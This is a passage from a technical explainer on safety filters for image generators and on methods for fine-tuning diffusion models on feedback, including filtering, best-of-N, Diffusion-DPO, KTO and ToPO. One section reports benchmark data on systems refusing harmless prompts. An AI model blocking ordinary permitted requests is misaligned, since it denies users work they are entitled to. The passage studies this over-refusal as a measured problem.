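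The share of unsafe images shown was 1.64% for the previous model, Images 2.0, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance. OpenAI also notes that its automated grader can make mistakes. These figures describe the version before Images 2.6, which has its own system card. ETV Bharat's *ChatGPT Can Now Create Animated GIFs And Retain Reference Images* (2026) reports that Images 2.6 came out on 4 November 2026.

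OpenAI's *System Card* for Images 2.0 (April 2026) reports results separately for the prompt check and the image check. The generator made 3,112 images from adversarial prompts, and a grader judged that 685 of them broke the policy. The image check caught 598 of these and the prompt check caught 529. Together they caught 658 (96.1%) and missed 27. They would have missed about 20 if their errors were independent, so they tend to miss some of the same images. The prompt check caught only 60 images that the image check missed, so most of the protection comes from the image check.

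The April card also reports results for the "thinking" mode of Images 2.0, which OpenAI trained to turn unsafe requests into safe images. In this mode, 6.7% of images broke the policy, compared with 22.0% in the ordinary mode. The checks caught 87.5% of these violations, a smaller share than in the ordinary mode, perhaps because the training had already eliminated the obvious cases. Despite the lower catch rate, 99.2% of the thinking mode's outputs were safe or blocked, against 99.1% in the ordinary mode.

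Companies also rely on the two approaches to different degrees. *A Safety Report*, an assessment of models from several companies, found a safe rate of 52% for Google's Nano Banana Pro and 40% for ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 on a benchmark of risky prompts. Nano Banana Pro tends to make a milder version of the image, while Seedream tends to block the request or, if its filters miss it, produce a highly toxic image.

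### Harmless requests that get blocked

OpenAI's tables contain only prompts meant to elicit unsafe images, so they don't show how often the system blocks harmless ones. A system that refused every request would show no unsafe images and so get a perfect score on that measure.

In *OVERT*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured this error on an earlier generation of models. They had a language model write prompts that sound dangerous but aren't, such as one for a tutorial on destroying infrastructure with fireworks in the video game Minecraft. For comparison, they paired each prompt with a harmful counterpart.

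| System | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT | 51.7% | 76.3% |
| FLUX1.1-Pro | 35.9% | 54.6% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 48.6% |
| DALL·E 3 through OpenAI's developer interface | 18.5% | 57.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with a separate image checker | 2.0% | 3.0% |

These rates are much higher than ordinary users would see, because Cheng and colleagues kept only prompts that another model often refused. They found that systems which are safer on harmful prompts generally refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But the developer version of DALL·E 3 refused more harmful prompts and fewer harmless ones than either Imagen 3 or FLUX1.1-Pro. For illegal activities, both FLUX1.1-Pro and DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT refused harmless prompts more often than harmful ones.

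Most of these refusals could have come from checks on either the prompt or the image. FLUX1.1-Pro's refusals come from a check of the finished image, so its results give the closest estimate here of how often images are wrongly rejected. It blocked 86.5% of the harmless prompts about violence but only 3% of those about public information on organisations. Some of these blocks may have been correct, because a harmless prompt can still produce a harmful image.

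The evidence on newer systems is mainly anecdotal. In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user of the company's gpt-image-2 model complains that the system blocked a finished image as sexual, and adds that ChatGPT accepts many such requests. Even a low error rate would affect many people, because OpenAI's users create 4 billion images a week, according to Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026). If the system wrongly blocked one image for every thousand created, it would wrongly block 4 million a week.

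Wrongly blocked images would matter even more if developers trained the generator on them. OpenAI writes in the Images 2.5 card that it retrains its safety classifier on feedback it has collected, and it used policy violations from DALL·E 3's early trial to improve that system. Neither card states whether blocked images also train the generator. Developers could use them that way, for example as the rejected images in preference pairs, but they would need to check the labels first. Suppose one request in a thousand is unsafe, and the system blocks 95% of unsafe requests and 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it would block 950 unsafe ones and 9,990 harmless ones. A generator trained to avoid all the blocked images would mostly learn to avoid harmless ones.

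## Keeping accepted images and retraining on them

The simplest way to improve a generator with verdicts on its own images is to throw out the rejected ones and train on the rest. One round has four steps:

1. The generator makes several images for each of many prompts.
2. People or an automated scorer judge the images.
3. The developers keep the accepted images, each with its prompt.
4. They fine-tune the generator on these pairs, usually with the same squared error as in pre-training.

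The new generator can then make the images for another round. Anyone who can fine-tune a generator can use this method, because it needs no special training algorithm. But training leaves out the rejected images, so the generator gets no examples of what to avoid.

### How the mix changes from round to round

Take again the prompt for which the generator makes type A 70% of the time, B 20% and C 10%. Suppose the generator makes images in pairs, and a judge who always prefers C to B and B to A keeps the better one. The judge keeps an A only if both images are A, which happens in 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, of pairs. In 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of pairs neither image is a C, so B gets 81 − 49, or 32%, and C gets the remaining 19%. If the generator learns to reproduce the kept images exactly, these become its new shares, and the next round starts from them:

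| Rounds | A | B | C | Chance that two images differ in type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 20% | 10% | 46% |
| 1 | 49% | 32% | 19% | 62% |
| 2 | 24% | 42% | 34% | 65% |
| 3 | 6% | 37% | 57% | 53% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 18% | 81% | 30% |
| 5 | under 0.01% | 3% | 97% | 7% |

Three rounds have the same effect as keeping the best of eight images from the original generator, and five rounds the best of 32, because each round doubles the number. Variety first rises and then falls, as it does with the KL penalty.

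The resemblance to the KL penalty is exact. Anil, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping*, show that selection solves the same problem of reward minus a penalty for change, but with a reshaped reward. Let F(x) be the share of the generator's images that score lower than image x, and suppose there are no ties. In a pair, x beats its rival with probability F(x), so its new probability is

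p₁(x) = 2 · p₀(x) · F(x)

This is the earlier solution, p₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z, with log F(x) in place of r(x)/β. An image in the middle of the ranking stays as likely as before, one that beats 90% of the others becomes 1.8 times as likely, and the best becomes twice as likely. Only the ranking matters, so exaggerated gaps between scores do no extra harm. Keeping the best of N changes the multiplier to N · F(x)^(N − 1), so one round can make an image at most N times as likely.

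Selection is also convenient for diffusion models because it limits how much they change and doesn't require computing the probabilities of finished images. The KL penalty depends on those probabilities, which are too hard to compute for these models.

### Weighting images by a learned reward

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe an early example of the whole process in *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to make 27,528 images from simple prompts about objects, numbers, colours and backgrounds, such as "two blue dogs in the forest". People marked each image as good or bad depending on whether it matched the prompt. They marked 70% of the images as good when the prompt specified only a colour, but 34% when it specified only a number.

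A small network on top of CLIP then learned to predict these labels (1 for good, 0 for bad). The researchers also trained it to pick out the original prompt from altered versions, such as "red dog" from "green dog" and "blue dog". This made its predictions more accurate, especially for prompts it had not seen.

Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned the generator on all the images, giving each one a weight instead of accepting or rejecting it. The method is called reward-weighted likelihood, and it minimises

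average of −r(x) · log p(x) over generated images + β · average of −log p(x) over real images

where r(x) is the predicted label and p(x) is the probability that the generator makes image x for its prompt. Lowering −log p(x) makes an image more likely, and an image with a reward of 0.9 has nine times as much influence as one with 0.1. If every reward were exactly 1 or 0, this would be the same as keeping or discarding images. Suppose half of the images for a prompt are right and earn 0.9, and the other half are wrong and earn 0.1. Without the second term, exact training would raise the share of right images from 50% to 90%.

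The second term uses 625,000 real captioned pictures to keep the generator from forgetting what it learned in pre-training. Its weight, β, is unrelated to the β of the KL penalty.

Nine raters compared images from the old and new generators for each of 120 prompts. Half of the prompts were about objects that had not appeared in the feedback. In 50% of the comparisons, at least seven of the nine raters thought the new generator's images matched the prompt better. Image quality got slightly worse. At least seven raters preferred the old generator's quality in 15% of comparisons and the new one's in 10%.

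FID, which measures the distance from real photographs, shows how much the additional data helped:

| Fine-tuned on | FID (lower is better) | Average predicted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original generator) | 13.97 | 0.43 |
| Images that people labelled | 26.59 | 0.69 |
| The same, plus 16,000 unlabelled generated images | 21.02 | 0.79 |
| The same, plus real images | 16.76 | 0.79 |

Training on the labelled images alone nearly doubled the FID. Adding real images undid most of the remaining damage without lowering the reward. Even so, the final generator sometimes made oversaturated pictures, drew the same object twice, or made less varied images for a prompt. Lee and colleagues suspect that the oversaturation came from training on similarly oversaturated images that raters had marked as good. The raters judged whether an image matched its prompt, so a garish picture of two blue dogs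 could be marked as good if the prompt asked for two blue dogs.

### Choosing images without changing the generator

A reward model can also improve the images people see without training the generator. In best-of-N, the generator makes N images for a prompt, and people see only the one with the highest score. The generator's weights stay the same, so the generator itself does not improve.

Lee and colleagues tried a version of this with the original generator, making 16 images per prompt and keeping the best four. Compared with four random images, at least seven of nine raters preferred the selected ones for matching the prompt in 46% of cases, and image quality did not suffer. When raters compared the selected images with the fine-tuned generator's, they clearly preferred the fine-tuned generator's for matching the prompt in 20% of cases and the selected ones in 10%. For quality, the figures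 were 3% and 20%.

So selection alone brought most of the improvement and avoided the damage. But it makes every request more expensive, because the service has to generate four images for each one it shows, whereas a developer pays for fine-tuning once.

The benefit of increasing N also shrinks as N grows. If a prompt's scores are normally distributed, the best of 4 images scores on average 1.0 standard deviation above the mean, the best of 16 scores 1.8 above, and the best of 64 scores 2.3 above.

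### Training on the best of N

*RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) gets around these diminishing returns by fine-tuning the generator on the best image for each prompt and then repeating the process. Each round draws its images from a better generator, so N can stay small. Generating, scoring and training are separate steps, so the computer needs to hold only one model in memory at a time. Developers can also inspect the kept images before training and may notice if the scorer gives high scores to some odd feature.

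Dong and colleagues tested this on a narrow problem. Stable Diffusion 1.5 makes poor images at 256 × 256 pixels, a size it could handle early in its training. They used ten one-word prompts, such as "cat" and "truck", and an automated aesthetic score as the reward. The average score rose from 4.63 to 6.14 after 8.4 minutes of training on one graphics processor. DDPO, a reinforcement learning method, took 415 minutes to reach similar scores. The same scorer selected the training images and graded the results, so these figures mainly show that the method is fast.

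*DreamSync* (Sun, Fu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) replaced the single score with two tests. A language model wrote 28,250 prompts and a set of TIFA-style questions about each one. The generator, SDXL, made eight images per prompt. An image passed if it scored above 0.9 on the questions, which a VLM answered, and above 0.6 with an aesthetic judge. If several images for a prompt passed, the researchers kept only the best-looking one, so that easy prompts would not fill the training set. They ran three rounds and stopped when the gains became small.

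After retraining, the VLM answered 85.2% of TIFA questions correctly, up from 83.5%, and the share of images with no wrong answers rose from 45.5% to 49.2%. The same VLM had selected the training images, but the gain was similar when measured with a different VLM, from 90.1% to 92.0%. For human evaluation, Sun and colleagues first asked raters which of two images matched the prompt better, but the raters agreed poorly. The researchers then asked about eight specific questions per image for 1,060 prompts, and the share of correct answers rose from 70.9% before retraining to 74.3% after.

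A filter can only keep images that the generator already makes. If one image in ten for a prompt is good enough, eight attempts have a 57% chance of producing at least one good image. If only one in a hundred is, the chance is 8%. In the first round of DreamSync, somewhat more than a quarter of the prompts had an image that passed, and the others contributed nothing to training. The hardest prompts, where the generator most needs to improve, are therefore the most likely to drop out. For "the eye of the planet Jupiter", SDXL drew a human eye. Each round of training made the picture look more like Jupiter, but none got it right.

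*CRAFT* uses more detailed versions of the original prompts to generate better candidate images. It pairs these images with the original prompts, so the generator learns to make the richer image from the plain request. The method keeps images only if the detailed prompt scored higher than the original on all three of its automated scorers. This left 2,312 images for SDXL. The researchers used the best 100, giving more weight to those that scored far above the others for the same prompt.

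SDXL's average ImageReward score on HPDv2 prompts rose from 0.82 to 1.31, while the best competing method, which trains on preference pairs, reached 1.10. ImageReward was not one of the three scores used to select images, so this rise is better evidence of improvement than a rise in one of those three would be. Fine-tuning took 4 GPU-hours, compared with 63 to 638 for the competing methods, but the 4 hours exclude the time needed to generate and score tens of thousands of candidate images.

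The researchers attribute the result to careful selection, though their comparison only partly supports this. Training on the top 100 images gave an ImageReward score of 1.14, and training on all 2,312 gave 0.99. But 500 images picked at random from the same set gave 1.11, and even the 500 with the lowest scores gave 1.04. Selection can't explain why a random sample did better than the full set. The runs also differed in length, from 200 training steps for the top 100 to 1,000 for the full set, so the longest run may have gone on too long.

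Anil and colleagues generated 100 images per prompt with Stable Diffusion 2, kept the 10 with the highest VQAScore, and fine-tuned the generator on only the noisier stages of these images. The fine-tuned version then runs the first three-quarters of the steps for each new image, and the original version runs the rest. The average VQAScore rose from 66.9 to 71.9, compared with 70.5 when they trained on all the steps. DDPO scored 65.7, slightly below the original generator. They explain that the final score is harder to predict from a half-formed image, but the early steps are easier to learn, so the best results come from a compromise between the two.

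### When filtering does not help

Two studies from 2026 found little or no benefit from training on accepted images. *Unified Text-Image Generation with Weakness-Targeted Post-Training* (2026) compared filtering training examples with weighting them on BAGEL, a model that writes out its reasoning before generating an image. A VLM scored 357,300 examples. Fine-tuning only on those that scored at least 0.5 did not improve BAGEL's results on four benchmarks, including GenEval. Weighting every example by its score did better than filtering on every benchmark.

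The filter was mild. It kept 57% of the examples, so even a model that matched the filtered data exactly would be at most 1/0.57, or about 1.75, times as likely to produce a good image. It also treated an image that scored 0.51 the same as one that scored 0.99. The result is therefore stronger evidence against a low threshold than against selection in general.

In *UniEvo-VL* (2026), the generator made a new image from an instruction revised after a critique of the first image. If the new image was accepted, the researchers used it as the training target for the original prompt, much as *CRAFT* does with its detailed prompts. None of the fine-tuning recipes they tried improved the generator. The two projects differ in too many ways for a comparison to explain why only *CRAFT* worked.

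### What happens if the loop never stops

DreamSync stopped after three rounds, but some retraining loops have no planned end. The image service Midjourney offers four images for each prompt, and users choose which to enlarge. JourneyDB, a public dataset, contains only the enlarged images. A generator trained on such data learns from images that users of earlier generators chose, even if its developers never meant to collect feedback.

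Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out the effects of repeatedly retraining on chosen images. In their model, a user sees K images and picks image x with probability e^r(x) divided by the sum of e^r over all K images, where r is an image's reward. For two images, this is the Bradley–Terry model. These users are less consistent than the judge in the first example. If A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, one round of choosing between two images changes their shares to 58, 26 and 16%, compared with 49, 32 and 19% for that judge.

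The next generator trains only on the images that users picked. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r then rises in every round by at least

((K − 1)/K) · Var(e^r) / e^(r*)

where Var is the variance over the generator's current images and r* is the highest reward among the images the first generator can make. In the example, the average starts at 1.98 and the variance is 3.71. With K = 2, the guaranteed rise is ½ × 3.71/7.39, or 0.25, and the actual rise is 0.50. As long as some images are better than others, the variance is above zero and the average keeps rising. It approaches its maximum, e^(r*), and the variance approaches zero.

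The proof requires each new generator to match the distribution of the picked images exactly, which no real network trained on a limited number of images does. It also requires that the reward have an upper limit and stay the same from round to round, and that people choose according to the formula. The maximum covers only images that the first generator could already make, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the loop will produce anything better.

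Variety disappears over repeated rounds, and in the limit the generator makes only images with the highest reward. If several kinds of image share that reward, they keep their original proportions, as they do under a KL penalty. When K is very large, each round multiplies an image's probability by e^r and then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. Training for t rounds therefore gives the same result as training once with a KL penalty at β = 1/t. Four rounds give the β = 0.25 row of the earlier table, where C ended up with 96%.

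Mixing in real images in every round prevents this collapse. Suppose half of each round's training images come from a fixed collection with the original mix of 70, 20 and 10%, and the other half are the better images from pairs. The shares then settle at about 45, 23 and 32% and stay there. Ferbach and colleagues prove, for their own model, that the reward stays above its starting level. They also prove that the KL divergence from the starting point stays below a fixed limit if the picked images make up less than 1/K of the training data. With K = 2 and one-third picked images, the limit is log 2, or 0.69. With real images mixed in, however, the reward no longer reaches its maximum.

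They tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and trucks. A classifier took the place of the users. When it rewarded images that looked like airplanes, the generator ended up making almost nothing else, as expected. In another test, the reward was the classifier's confidence, whatever class it recognised. Its confidence was higher for some classes than for others, and the proportions of the classes became more unequal over ten rounds. When real images made up two-thirds of the training data, the proportions stayed roughly equal while the reward rose and then levelled off.

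Dishonest curation can also steer such a loop away from what most users want. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) shows that adding real images may not be enough to prevent this.

### When people's tastes follow the images

The assumption of a fixed reward is doubtful over many rounds, because people may come to like what they often see. In an extreme version of the A, B and C example, users always prefer the more common type. A's share then grows from 70% to 91% after one round and 99% after two, although C would have won under the original preferences.

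Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, study a gentler version. One list of numbers describes each image's features, and another describes what users currently like. An image gets a higher reward when the two lists match more closely. After each round, the users' list moves a small fraction of the way towards the average features of the new generator's images.

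If the generator trains only on picked images, any type of image can end up as the only type it produces. Wei and colleagues prove that a type with a large enough initial lead, both in the generator's output and in users' tastes, will take over completely, which they call "winner lock-in". If every round includes enough real images, the system instead settles into the same final state wherever it starts.

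The proof requires a very large share of real data, and how large depends on how consistently users choose the image that best matches their taste. At the level of consistency in the paper's main experiments, the proof allows picked images to make up less than a ten-billionth of the training data. Wei and colleagues note that this is a worst-case figure, and much less real data was enough in practice. On CIFAR-10, simulated users who started out preferring airplanes raised the share of airplanes from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. Users who started out preferring cats got mostly cats. When 90% of the training images were real, the classes stayed close to equal in both cases.

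These runs provide little evidence about the effect of changing tastes in particular. The users' preferences moved only 1% of the way towards the generator's output in each round, so they were still mostly the same after 20 rounds. A generator adapting to users with a fixed liking for airplanes would have behaved in nearly the same way. Runs with other rates of change also locked in, but none of the experiments measured how fast real people's tastes shift.

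The choice of real images also matters. Wei and colleagues tried to keep frogs, horses, ships and trucks each at 8% or more of the output, although the simulated users preferred airplanes. When half of the training data was an even mix of real images, all four classes had fallen below 8% after 20 rounds. A mix calculated to protect them kept them between 8.4% and 11.3%, even though real images made up only a third of the data.

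## Learning from pairs of preferred and rejected images

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the generator on both images of a preference pair, making the preferred one more likely and the rejected one less likely. Retraining on accepted images makes no use of the rejected ones. DPO doesn't need a separate reward model, and it can use pairs that people judged years ago, whereas reinforcement learning needs new images for every update. Lai and colleagues also describe reinforcement learning as unstable and expensive.

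### Turning the reward formula around

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, developed the method for language models. They start from the solution given earlier for reward minus a KL penalty:

p*(x) = p₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x) = β · log(p*(x)/p₀(x)) + β · log Z

So the change in an image's probability reveals its reward, up to the constant β · log Z. Nobody can compute this constant for a real generator, because Z is a sum over every possible image. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and the constant is the same for two images with the same prompt, so it cancels. If p is the generator in training, x_w the preferred image and x_l the rejected one, the loss for a pair is

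−log σ( β · log(p(x_w)/p₀(x_w)) − β · log(p(x_l)/p₀(x_l)) )

This holds in the earlier example with three types of image. At β = 1, type C's share rose from 10% to 37%, a factor of 3.7, and type A's fell from 70% to 35%, a factor of 0.5. The difference log 3.7 − log 0.5 is 2.0, which equals the gap between C's reward of 2 and A's reward of 0.

The loss is the same one that trains a reward model, with β · log(p/p₀) as the score. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, this form can represent any set of preferences that fits the Bradley–Terry model. In practice, the loss treats a pair with only one vote as unanimous, and it keeps falling as the gap between the two images' scores widens. The KL penalty then restrains training less than the derivation suggests, so the result also depends on when developers stop training.

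DPO also has a drawback. It changes the generator but doesn't produce a separate reward model, which developers could use to score images for prompts that nobody has judged and reuse for their next generator.

### Denoising errors instead of probabilities

A language model can calculate the probability of a sentence by multiplying the probabilities of its words. *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision* (2025) explains that calculating the probability of an image is harder for a diffusion model, which would have to add up the probabilities of all the paths from noise that could end in that image.

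Diffusion-DPO, which Wallace, Dang and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses denoising errors instead. *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models* (2024) sets out the derivation:

1. Compare whole paths from noise to image, averaged over the paths that could have led to each of the two images.
2. Move this average outside the function −log σ. The function is convex, so the new loss is never lower than the old one (Jensen's inequality), and reducing it also puts a limit on the old one.
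3. Replace the generator's own paths, which are unknown, with the paths that result from adding noise to the finished images.
4. Express the probability of each step through the squared error of the noise prediction. A smaller error means a more likely step.

The third step is an approximation, so the limit from the second step holds only approximately. Let e be the error of the generator in training and e⁰ the error of the base model on the same noisy image. The loss becomes

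−log σ( −β · [ (e_w − e⁰_w) − (e_l − e⁰_l) ] )

This β also absorbs constants such as the number of denoising steps, so typical values are in the thousands. Flow models can use the same loss, computed from errors in the direction they predict.

For one update, the computer adds noise to both images, has both models predict it, and compares the four errors. Here is an invented example with β = 2,000:

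| | Base model's error | Trained model's error | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred image | 0.2000 | 0.1996 | −0.0004 |
| Rejected image | 0.1800 | 0.1801 | +0.0001 |

The rejected image has the smaller error in both models, but the loss depends only on how much each image's error changes between the models. These changes differ by −0.0005, and multiplying by −2,000 gives a gap of 1. As in the reward model example, a gap of 1 means a predicted chance of 73% and a loss of 0.31.

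The update moves the prediction for the preferred image towards the true noise and the prediction for the rejected image away from it. Lowering the preferred image's error by another 0.0001, or raising the rejected image's error by the same amount, would reduce the loss by about 0.05. Both changes are weighted by β times one minus the predicted probability, the same weighting as for a reward model. The weight is about 540 here. It was 1,000 at the start of training, when the two models were identical, and would be about 1,460 if the gap were −1. Rafailov and colleagues found that a language model could degenerate without this weighting.

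### What Diffusion-DPO did for SDXL

Wallace and colleagues trained SDXL on the second version of Pick-a-Pic. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToPO*, later tested the released model against their own method, which also appears in the table:

| Version of SDXL | PickScore | ImageReward | GenEval average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.87 | 0.74 | 57.8% |
| Fine-tuned on preferred images only | 21.48 | 0.65 | 54.6% |
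| Diffusion-DPO | 22.26 | 0.93 | 59.2% |
| ToPO | 22.27 | 1.03 | 61.7% |

Training SDXL on the preferred images alone made it worse, while training on the pairs improved it. *InPO* (2025) reports the same pattern and attributes the first result to Pick-a-Pic's images being worse than those SDXL already makes. A generator that imitates them gets worse, but it can still learn from the difference between a bad image and a slightly better one. However, Diffusion-DPO did worse than the original model on GenEval's prompts about position, getting 10.8% right compared with 12.8%.

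Diffusion-DPO's improvement over the original SDXL may have been hard for people to see. In a blind study with 16 participants and 300 prompts, Xu and colleagues' own version of SDXL won 66.0% of comparisons with the original and 63.3% of comparisons with Diffusion-DPO. If Diffusion-DPO were much better than the original, the second figure should be clearly lower. This is only rough evidence, because the study allowed ties and didn't compare Diffusion-DPO with the original directly.

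### Likes and dislikes of single images

Diffusion-DPO needs two images for the same prompt, so it can't learn from a user's "like" on a single image. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (Li, Kallidromitis et al., 2024) introduced Diffusion-KTO, which doesn't need pairs. The method is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who proposed that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

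For each image, Diffusion-KTO estimates β · log(p/p₀) at a single denoising step and subtracts a reference value calculated from unrelated images to get g. Training increases σ(g) for liked images and σ(−g) for disliked ones. The slope of σ is 0.25 at zero but only 0.02 at −4, so a liked image with a very negative g has little influence on training. In DPO, by contrast, a pair with a gap of −4 gets 98% of the maximum weight. Diffusion-KTO should therefore be less sensitive to careless labels.

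Li and colleagues tested the method on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They split Pick-a-Pic's pairs into 237,530 liked images, which had won at least once, and 690,538 disliked images, which had never won. People preferred the resulting model's images to the original model's 75% of the time, to those from a model fine-tuned on preferred images 72% of the time, and to those from Diffusion-DPO 69% of the time. The study had 300 responses in total. If each comparison got a third of them, the margin of error is about nine percentage points.

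Automated scores were less favourable to Diffusion-KTO. In Xu and colleagues' tests, its ImageReward score was 0.62, compared with 0.64 for fine-tuning on preferred images. The labels also came from comparisons between images rather than real likes and dislikes, so a good image counted as disliked if its only opponent was better.

### Human choices during training

In *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2023) had people judge new images throughout training. Their method, D3PO, treats each denoising step as a separate decision. At each step, the generator draws a slightly cleaner image from a normal distribution, so the probability of one step is easy to calculate, although the probability of the whole image is not. When a person prefers one of two final images, D3PO treats every step that led to it as better than the matching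 step for the other image. With 20 steps, one choice gives 20 training examples, but some of them will be wrong, because an image rejected for a malformed hand may have had the better layout.

To improve how well images matched their prompts, the researchers generated two images for each of 4,000 prompts, collected choices from 16 people, used them to update the generator, and repeated this ten times. Other people then compared four versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 300 new prompts. They chose the image from the version trained with D3PO 55.7% of the time, compared with 18.7% for Lee and colleagues' reward-weighted method, 14.7% for the original and 11% for fine-tuning on preferred images.

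D3PO also made deformed hands less common. People sorted 1,000 images of "1 hand" in each of five rounds, which avoided training a reward model to recognize normal hands. New images show the generator's current faults, but labeling them takes a lot of work. Ten rounds of 4,000 pairs require 40,000 choices for a single improvement. In the experiments with human labels on hands, anime characters and safety, each round's generator became the base model for the next, which weakens the penalty for changing the model.

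### Pairs from older generators

Most developers still use stored pairs, which become less useful as generators improve. According to *FestDPO*, the images in the second version of Pick-a-Pic come from Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 and variants of SDXL. SDXL could still learn from the differences between these images. But if one image was preferred because the other has a badly blurred face, a generator that never blurs faces can learn little from the pair.

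Newer models can be trained on newer preference data. *Linear-DPO* (2026) uses Pick-a-Pic for the older Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, but trains Stable Diffusion 3 Medium on a high-quality subset of HPDv3, which includes images from that same model.

*When Preference Labels Fall Short* (2026) builds pairs from professional photographs in HPDv3 and uses only the 512 whose preferred images have the highest PickScores, about one for every 1,700 pairs in Pick-a-Pic. Because PickScore was trained on the original Pick-a-Pic choices, those users' tastes still affect which photographs are used to train the generator.

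### When both images become less likely

Diffusion-DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the change in the preferred image's error and the change in the rejected image's error. If the preferred image's error in the example had risen from 0.2000 to 0.2030 and the rejected image's from 0.1800 to 0.1835, the gap would still be 1 and the loss still 0.31, although the generator had become worse at both images. An error can't fall below zero but can rise without limit, so in the long run raising the rejected image's error is the easier way to reduce the loss.

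Fu, Wang and colleagues observed this in *Diffusion-SDPO* (2025). When they trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Diffusion-DPO for 2,000 steps, the gap widened as intended, but both errors tended to rise, and the images became oversaturated and developed unnatural textures. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports a similar problem in language models, where preferred and rejected answers both become much less likely after DPO, even on test data. It gives the similarity between the two answers as an important cause. Two pictures for the same prompt also have a lot in common, so training a model away from one can move it away from the other too.

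Fu and colleagues' remedy is to weaken the push from the rejected image whenever it would harm the preferred one. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the two errors, meaning the directions of change that raise each error fastest. To a first approximation, the preferred image's error doesn't rise as long as the weight λ on the rejected image satisfies

λ ≤ ‖g_w‖² / (g_w · g_l)

If the dot product of the two images' error gradients, g_w · g_l, is zero or negative, moving away from the rejected image does not raise the preferred image's error, so the rejected image keeps its full weight. If instead g_w = (2, 1) and g_l = (3, 4), learning from the preferred image lowers its error in proportion to 2² + 1², or 5, while moving away from the rejected image raises that error in proportion to 2 × 3 + 1 × 4, or 10. Halving the rejected image's weight makes the two effects cancel.

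Computing these gradients for all of the network's weights would be slow, so the researchers use the gradients with respect to its predictions instead. This adds only about one second to a 183-second training step. To allow for the approximation, they set λ well below the limit.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, five automated scorers preferred the new version's images to Diffusion-DPO's 67.9% of the time on average. But the best setting there used only a tenth of the permitted weight, which removes most of the rejected image's influence. Fine-tuning on preferred images alone did about as well, with an ImageReward score of 0.66 against 0.62 for the new method and 0.17 for Diffusion-DPO. The rejected images were more useful for SDXL:

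| Training method | ImageReward, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | ImageReward, SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.05 | 0.90 |
| Preferred images only | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.17 | 1.02 |
| Diffusion-DPO with limited λ | 0.62 | 1.03 |

The limit on λ made little difference for SDXL, so it seems to matter most where ordinary Diffusion-DPO does badly.

### Which part of the image earned the verdict

A preference pair doesn't show why the rater chose one image over the other. Given two pictures for "a robot with black visor and number 42 on its chest", a rater may prefer the first because its number is legible, but the pictures also differ in pose, lighting and background. Diffusion-DPO applies the preference equally to the whole picture and all denoising steps, although the layout forms in the early steps and the digits in later ones.

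ToPO, short for token-oriented preference optimisation, estimates which differences matter without asking people to mark them (a token is a word or part of a word in the prompt). It works in four steps:

1. Add the same noise to both images at four noise levels, and have the frozen base model predict it.
2. Compare the two errors at each location. If they are 0.1 and 0.4, the difference is 0.3, whichever image won. Locations and noise levels with larger differences get more weight.
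3. Use the base model's cross-attention, the part of the network that links words to areas of the image, to find the words whose areas differ most. Give those areas extra weight.
4. Multiply the errors in Diffusion-DPO's loss by these weights. The human choice still decides which image to favour.

If the digits fill 5% of the picture, they make up 5% of the comparison under Diffusion-DPO. Tripling their weight would raise their share to about 14%. ToPO also adds a smaller loss term that compares both images with a blend of the two.

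In the blind study on SDXL, people preferred ToPO to Diffusion-DPO in 63.3% of comparisons overall, in 70.7% for visual appeal and in 65.3% for matching the prompt. Xu and colleagues also trained SDXL three times with each method, using the same data and 500 updates. ToPO raised the average ImageReward score from 0.93 to 1.03, while PickScore stayed about the same.

The gap between the two methods is much larger on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with ImageReward scores of 0.81 for ToPO and 0.25 for Diffusion-DPO, mostly because Diffusion-DPO made the starting model worse. Both runs started from a version already fine-tuned on preferred images, which scored 0.64, so ToPO gained 0.17 and Diffusion-DPO lost 0.39.

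ToPO's uneven weights raised the PickScore of Stable Diffusion 1.5 even when their positions were shuffled randomly. The score was 21.24 with equal weights, 21.38 with shuffled weights, and 21.54 with correctly placed weights. Nearly half of the gain therefore remained after shuffling, though each figure comes from a single run.

In a test with 300 cases, the weights also favoured words for colours, shapes and textures, which got 26% to 40% more weight than other words in the prompt. Words for numbers and positions got slightly less, but the difference could be due to chance. ToPO's link between words and image areas therefore gives no extra emphasis to numbers and positions, which are two of the things that generators most often get wrong. ToPO also requires a model that predicts noise and has cross-attention, so developers would have to adapt it for flow models.

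## Raising a reward score by gradients and reinforcement learning

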